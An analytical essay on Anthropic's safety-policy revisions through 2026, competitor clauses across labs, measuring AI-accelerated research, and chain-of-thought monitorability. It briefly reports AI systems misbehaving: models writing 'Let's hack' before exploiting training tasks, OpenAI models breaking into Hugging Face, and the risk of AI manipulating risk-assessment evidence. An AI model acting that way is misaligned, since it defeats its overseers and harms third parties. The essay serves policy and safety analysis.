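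Anthropic published version 2.2 of its safety policy on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3. Until then, the security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

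Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky's account suggests that a lack of time also influenced the change. He writes that some people at the company had thought the standard covered such employees, and he considers that goal unrealistic given how little time Anthropic turned out to have.

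### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language on February 24, 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version lists in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

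The most important safeguard to change from a requirement to a recommendation was security against governments. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by state-level adversaries once a model could dramatically accelerate AI research. That roughly corresponds to level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organization. Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever other companies do.

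In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The tests had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

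Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act once a model crossed a threshold, but ambiguous results persuade nobody. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

These policies responded to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

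Anthropic also argued that the highest security levels might be impossible for one company to reach, citing RAND's judgment that level 5 is "currently not possible." But the standard it changed was closer to level 4. Karnofsky made the stronger argument. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then except by pausing, possibly for years. He thought a pause on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf.

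The last reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky felt that the company's risk assessments were under "distortive pressure." Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its AI-research thresholds, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective.

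This admission is candid, and the flaw is real. But Anthropic could also have fixed it by keeping the consequences and letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

The policy always allowed for revisions, and Karnofsky denies that a voluntary pause was one of its core goals. He wanted it to push companies to build safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and create more agreement about the risks. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not back out of, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

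Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, writes in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes an older exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions "are very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answers that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

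Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who promised what. A different commenter pointed out that Amodei stood to gain a great deal from Anthropic's stock market listing, as did Karnofsky through his marriage.

Habryka is persuasive about what Anthropic employees said, and Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from those statements, because people were more comfortable with its racing when they believed it would stop. So employees initially described a stricter standard than the written policy set. Anthropic's drift therefore looks smaller when measured against the policy's text than against what its own staff believed.

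Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka calls it obviously unworkable. Mowshowitz thinks that announcing the change was much better than quietly breaking the rule later, but that Anthropic should still lose some trust over it.

### GovAI's assessment

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they were rather negative about the new version at first and became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect.

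They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so a retreat could spread the same way. They argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

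They credited Anthropic with not lowering any safeguard already in place and with explaining its decisions to proceed in a more structured way than any other frontier company. Their central argument was that Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the pause commitment and honored it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they considered the best choice.

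The comparison omits a commitment to a time-limited pause. Anthropic rejected a pause that might have lasted for years, but pausing for, say, two months after crossing a threshold would have been far less burdensome and would still have alerted governments and the public.

Later events make that option look feasible. Version 3.1 had made explicit that Anthropic could still pause when it saw fit, and on November 30, 2026 it did. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without a binding promise. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and had promised to admit he was wrong if it paused for a long time at a significant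 cost. Whether this pause meets that test depends on how long it lasts, which only Anthropic decides.

### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Two kinds of document partly replaced the old commitments. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. Each report must describe the dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the risk assessment and a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

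The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments," but Anthropic publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Its record so far is fairly good. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward program combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set that deadline in October, for a policy framework on the pace of AI research.

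The obvious weakness is that Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model beyond the AI-research threshold and has significant redactions. Version 3.2 improved on this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at any time and approve the reviewer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed two sections of the August report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not ask for any redactions. For the next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw extensive data beyond the report and had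 the right to disclose any redactions Anthropic made. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Under the old policy, a dispute like that could have decided whether Anthropic had to add safeguards, but now it mainly affects what people outside the company believe.

### Learning or drift

The four questions from the O-ring case have different answers for different revisions. Anthropic had set all of these rules in writing beforehand, except for the contents of ASL-4. That gap resembles the shuttle program's lack of an early standard for foam damage, because nobody can now say exactly how much protection Anthropic gave up when it stopped promising ASL-4.

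Anthropic changed its testing in version 2.0 mostly because a year of running the tests had taught it something about what they could and could not measure. The timing looks bad because the company had already missed its own requirements, but it disclosed the lapses and could return to a shorter interval at any time. The evidence for demoting the autonomy threshold is thinner, since the changelog records a change of opinion and no new result.

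Excluding insiders in version 2.2 looks the most like drift. The rule was eight days from taking effect, and Anthropic justified the change with an argument about likely attackers that it could have made a year earlier. The harm was probably small, since few employees had the access needed to steal the weights. Anthropic could have reversed the change later, but it could not have recovered weights stolen in the meantime.

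It was also one of three changes that relaxed the same kind of rule, each with its own explanation. Version 2.0 narrowed the security required at ASL-2 by dropping protection against people who train a copy on a model's answers. Version 2.2 narrowed the security required at ASL-3, and version 3.0 dropped the commitment to the level above.

Version 3.0 is the hardest to judge. Anthropic adopted it before the strictest rules applied, which is better than waiting until a model was ready for sale, but it expected those rules to apply soon. Over more than two years, it had gathered real evidence that the thresholds were hard to measure, that governments were slow and that the required security was out of reach. None of this evidence showed that a model past the thresholds would be less dangerous than Anthropic had thought in 2023.

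Anthropic therefore learned that its promise was too hard to keep, which does not mean the promise was unnecessary. The 2023 standard ruled out releasing a very capable model without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic now allows for such a release if its rivals are doing the same. This change fits the definition of cumulative drift, even though the company was unusually open about it. The board could restore the old wording at its next meeting, but restoring people's confidence in it would take much longer. A long pause also becomes more expensive with each contract Anthropic signs for computing power.

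### How the escape clause widened

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety policy that lets a company change its safeguards based on what its rivals do. The idea dates from the first such policies. In 2023 METR suggested that developers reserve the right to continue development if others were creating unacceptable risks and every other means of stopping them had failed. A company using the clause would have to say openly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was written on the assumption that evidence of danger would be much clearer than it is.

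Anthropic's first version was narrower than METR's suggestion and would have covered very little short of an "extreme emergency." Williams and Freund quote its example of one, in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI itself could help prevent that catastrophe.

Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The clause no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. If Anthropic used it, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The looser condition was arguably the most important change in version 2.0, but Anthropic did not list it among the notable changes in the changelog.

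Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic may therefore be the first to cross a dangerous threshold without the recommended safeguards, whereas the earlier clause applied only if another developer had crossed it or was about to.

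### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

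Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a much vaguer clause. The company describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little for society if only one developer used them. It adds that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. The clause does not identify an event that would trigger a change or set a minimum for Google's safeguards.

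| | What a rival has to do | What the company may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, version 2.0** | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| **Anthropic, version 3.4** | Nothing | Proceed without the industry-wide recommendations | Must keep ASL-3 protections and explain its decision |
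| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Relax its requirements for that danger | Must stay more protective than the rival |
| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Fail to adopt similar measures | Not adopt some measures itself | None stated in the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted of the three now in place, because it applies only after a specific event and sets a minimum level of safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires the fullest public explanation.

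### How the clauses can interlock

These clauses are all based on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. This reasoning can be sound for a single decision, as it was when Anthropic first released Claude. It becomes a problem when several companies reason this way in turn, because each release adds to the existing risk against which the next is judged.

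Suppose each company allows itself to release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest system already available, and every release uses the full allowance. After *n* releases, the riskiest system is 1.05^*n* times as risky as the riskiest one at the start. The table compares this with a rule that measures every release against the riskiest system at the start.

| Number of releases | Compared with the riskiest system so far | Compared with the riskiest system at the start |
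|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 1.05 |

After twenty releases, the risk is about 2.65 times higher, though each company can truthfully report that it added no more than 5%. This is a shifting baseline moved by several companies, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The two rules treat the first release the same way.

With an allowance of 2% per release, the risk grows by about half over twenty releases, and with 10% it grows almost sevenfold. The calculation is a worst case, because many releases would add no risk and better safeguards can make a new model safer than the one it replaces. If half of the twenty releases used the 5% allowance and the others left the maximum unchanged, the maximum would end up at 1.63 times its starting level.

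### Which clauses limit the increase

If two companies both made OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Either could lower its safeguards almost to the other's level, but not below it. A third company that had not made the promise could still lead both to lower theirs. The promise also covers safeguards rather than risk, so a more capable model with slightly better protection could satisfy it and still be more dangerous. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase addresses risk directly, but a company could easily decide that a 5% increase is not meaningful.

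Some clauses in Anthropic's policy can strengthen safeguards. If a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. This could offset much of the increase in risk. Suppose that after every five releases in the example, some company finds a way to cut the risk by 20% and all the others adopt it. After twenty releases, the risk would be only about 1.09 times its starting level instead of 2.65 times. But Anthropic promises only to make the effort, not to succeed, and it does not have to delay a release to keep that promise.

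Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

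These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November statement that it had met the AI-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. But neither promise covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones. A clear lead is also hard to establish, because companies keep their most advanced models secret.

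The remaining checks in that situation are procedural. If Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. When it considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also describe how its models compare with rivals' models and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

None of the three companies' clauses limits the total increase in risk from a fixed date, as the limit in the right-hand column of the table would. Anthropic's policy comes closest because it requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks others already pose. Readers could see the total rising by comparing Risk Reports over several years, provided Anthropic describes the risk in the same way each time.

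## Measuring when AI speeds up AI research

Several of Anthropic's remaining promises take effect only once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. That speedup is also the clearest current candidate for cumulative drift. Anthropic's staff have handed research tasks to Claude one by one, and each handover saved time. Together, the handovers could start recursive self-improvement and leave people unable to follow how the company builds its next model.

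Coding was the first major task that Anthropic's engineers handed over to Claude, and they now mostly direct it and review what it produces. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was contributing about eight times as much code as in earlier years, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Human review then became the bottleneck, so the company added an automated Claude reviewer, which checks code that Claude wrote and catches roughly a third of bugs before they reach production, according to Winsome Marketing.

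*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one Anthropic researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. Staff also described early signs of Claude working more independently on parts of model training.

Anthropic could immediately return any one of these tasks to people, but returning all of them would leave it far slower than its rivals. The company has said it would slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same, although it delayed one training run on its own in November. In its prospectus, it warns that parts of its work may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control."

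This could still turn out to be ordinary automation. Decades ago, programmers stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce, and few regret it. But a compiler translates a program that a person has designed, while Claude writes the program, reviews it and helps run the experiment that uses it.

### How the threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in October 2024. It feared that AI progress could become too fast and unpredictable for it to evaluate new dangers in time. It has since changed the definition four times.

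| Date | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| **October 2024** | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| **March 2025** | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: a model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| **February 2026** | One level: AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| **April 2026** | The doubling must be in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity |
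| **July 2026** | The overall pace must actually rise; AI that merely offsets a slowdown does not count |

The lower level from March 2025 mattered most in practice, because models would reach it first. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

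In its original review, METR (2026) found that evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no," and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because post-release evidence suggested that the model could not automate research. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

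On February 24, three months before METR's review appeared in May, Anthropic's policy adopted a new definition that covered acceleration as well as automation. The definition also removed the lower level, which Anthropic had admitted two weeks earlier was hard to rule out.

### Why 81 is twice as fast as 9

Anthropic's models can now cross the threshold in two ways. The first is by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is through a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which must meet three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the usual rate. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly be a substantial cause. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

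Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its computing power each year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Over two years, that compounds to 81-fold growth (9 × 9), which a developer working at double the rate would reach in one year. Eighteenfold growth in a year would fall far short of doubling the rate, even though 18 is twice 9.

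If computing power only triples in the example, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Researchers would have to work more than three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, tripling algorithmic progress with no extra computing power takes nine times as much effective labor (√9 = 3).

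Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. She thinks the figure today may be about ten, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. This is close to the average estimate from Anthropic's staff in October, which was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. But the staff voted with emoji in informal polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

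### From "less than 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2." It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had causes other than AI, but believed its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

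The private version was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," as Brinsa quotes it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in that version and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2." That seems right, since "less than 2" would be equally true of 1.1.

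In its review, published on November 5, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day and covered a later period. METR had spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

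Anthropic's prospectus changed over the same weeks. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred."
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. It deleted a sentence saying it had "not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold."

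The news appeared in Anthropic's risk disclosures nine days before the company's stock market debut. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is dated November 9 and describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. This is compatible with the determination, which covers the direction of Anthropic's research as a whole rather than one model. But someone who read only the system card would have gotten the opposite impression.

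### What the doubling is measured against

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

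When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures are too low, that accounts for part of the doubling.

Anthropic's threshold also uses a different comparison from METR's. It compares the current pace of research with the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and with the pace Anthropic would expect now without such help. The second comparison is stricter if other things have also sped up research. Suppose research moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is METR's tentative estimate. Without AI, research would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI has multiplied the pace by only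 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2).

The table repeats the calculation for METR's central figure and the two others that would not have surprised it.

| Current pace compared with the old one | Multiplied by AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Multiplied by AI, if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **1.3** | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| **2.0** | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| **3.0** | 2.14 | 1.50 |

On this strict reading, METR's central estimate falls short of the threshold. With an 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its old level. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compares the current pace only with the past one and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording gives her some support, because it requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation, a condition that would be redundant if AI had to account for all of it.

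### What nobody can observe

No one knows how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, because no comparable company does its research without it. Anthropic could take Claude away from some randomly chosen teams for a month and see how much they slowed down. That would be expensive, and it would measure the change in the teams' productivity, which is only one input to the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

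Outsiders disagree as well. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power used for experiments. A company has good reason to buy more of this computing power when its researchers become more productive, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for it brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labor and research computing both triple, so does progress, but labor accounts for only 55% of the increase, and some of that labor comes from new hires rather than AI.

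Tadepalli's argument weakens the 80% figure more than the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, since AI could be a substantial cause without being the main one. And if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for what that computing power contributed.

The evidence also arrives late. If the pace of research doubled overnight, an average over the previous twelve months would show only a 50% increase after six months and the full doubling only after a year. Outsiders wait even longer, because a company may use its newest models internally for months before releasing them, if it ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's system cards to about 1.7 in another, and then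 to 1.9 once METR added recent internal models.

Better tests would shorten the delay, but good ones are running out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) show in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, even in models that anyone can test.

Anthropic was therefore right to let its threshold depend on what it expects as well as what it observes. A company that waits for proof of a doubling will act about a year too late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. In all, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate worry, since publishing them might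 speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. Still, METR noted that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

### How quickly the acceleration could compound

The danger comes from the third part of the definition, in which acceleration leads to more acceleration. A pace that doubles and then stays constant is less alarming.

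Suppose research now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time researchers make as much progress as used to take two years. The next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on, so that all of them happen within two years. But if ideas get harder to find, and each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year, which is still extremely fast but leaves time to notice and respond.

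*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate that finding is.

Readers still reacted strongly to METR's assessment. Cotra calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that, taken at face value, it implies much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their timelines after the assessment. He made only minor changes to his own because he had already made major ones.

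Cotra's extrapolation starts from METR's estimate, so it does not independently confirm METR's work. If the doubling turns out to be a factor of 1.3 instead, much of the case for such short timelines is lost. People changed their forecasts because of a measurement they could not fully inspect, which shows how much the number matters.

### Whether the redefinitions were learning

The first two versions were improvements. In 2024 Anthropic added a danger that its original policy had not treated separately, and in 2025 it added a lower level to give earlier warning.

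Removing that lower level in February 2026 looks more like drift. Anthropic had set the level in advance and dropped it just as it was about to apply. The evidence at the time showed that the level was hard to test for, not that a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job was safe. In Anthropic's favor, the level mainly required it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had already begun writing such reports voluntarily. Version 3.0 also made sabotage by AI systems a separate risk with its own, lower threshold.

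In April, Anthropic said it was only clarifying its wording after readers found it unclear. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which takes much longer to reach. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by 46% (2^0.55). If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally, as in the policy's example, overall progress speeds up by only about 23%.

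The choice mattered because Anthropic staff were already reporting that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was testing that April, made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether AI had made all of their work four times as fast, but even half of the reported gain would have met the rejected definition. Anthropic's choice is defensible, since the threshold is supposed to detect runaway progress rather than a productive workforce, but it would be more convincing if the policy had kept the productivity measure as an early warning.

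The July revision took effect one week before the cutoff date of a Risk Report that put the acceleration at just under 2. The revision probably did not affect that result, although the timing looks suspicious. It excluded the case where AI offsets a slowdown elsewhere and progress stays level, whereas Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic also reasoned that there is less reason to expect a runaway loop if the pace is not rising, which is sound but incomplete. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

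As that exclusion shows, a company could hand nearly all of its research to AI and remain below the threshold as long as its overall pace did not increase, even if its staff had stopped understanding the work. The 2025 version came closer to measuring this because it was based on whether AI could do a person's job. The current version uses that standard only at the point where AI could replace the entire research staff.

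The November determination counts against the idea that Anthropic kept moving the threshold to avoid meeting it. Anthropic declared the threshold met while METR's best estimate was still uncertain and Anthropic's own newest model had not qualified. Securities law gave it a reason to, since a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus can face lawsuits. It also had far less to lose from the declaration than it would have had a year earlier, because it had since dropped its commitment to pause. The revised threshold therefore gives better warning than the old one did, but meeting it no longer commits Anthropic to pause.

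### What Anthropic has to do now

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects at this level of capability, regularly assess how its models behave, and try to find jailbreaks before outsiders do. The company also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything," and use AI to search them for security problems and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems.

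Much of this was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and reached its jailbreak goal in October. The logs most directly address the danger of losing track of the work, but reading them would be another task for Claude if Anthropic uses its own models to do it. In its recommendations for the whole industry, the company warns that AI systems at this level may do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

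Those recommendations go much further than Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. They include controls strong enough to stop any insider, even the chief executive, from misusing the models.

Even the firmer duties may not apply yet. For example, the rule on outside reviews of Risk Reports applies only if a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on models it has not yet built, and it says its newest released model falls short. Anthropic can therefore have met the threshold as a company without having a model that triggers the review. It says it is still "evaluating the implications."

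## Training choices that make a model's written reasoning less informative

Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development will work only if the people who read the logs can tell why a model acted as it did. Often the best evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Developers adopted chain of thought because it makes models more capable, and its value for safety was a lucky side effect. Developers can lose that value through decisions about cost or performance, and even through decisions meant to make a model safer.

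A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so for a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back at the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down your working in math. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard transformer can feed the result of a late stage of computation back into an early one only through the text it writes. Any long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through that text. People can usually follow the text because models learn to write from human language.

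A model's written reasoning also tends to be candid because developers usually don't grade it. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, they typically score only the final answer, so there is little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a training task. Developers can have a second AI system read the reasoning and block harmful actions.

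Written reasoning is also useful after something goes wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, says that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

### A shared resource that nobody manages

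Many teams inside a company affect how much a model's reasoning reveals, usually while working on something else.

| Decision | Why it looks sensible | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalize undesirable reasoning** | The model appears to reason more safely | The model may stop mentioning a problem without stopping the behavior |
| **Reward short reasoning** | Answers arrive sooner and cost less | The text may skip important steps |
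| **Train more heavily on results alone** | The model solves harder problems | The text may drift away from readable English |
| **Adopt a design that reasons without words** | A smaller, cheaper model performs better | The model needs to write less down |
| **Build a base model that predicts text better** | Most abilities improve | The model can do more without writing anything |

The team that makes each decision can measure the benefit within days. The loss of information mainly harms whoever later needs to understand the model, who may be a different team, an outside investigator or the victim of an accident.

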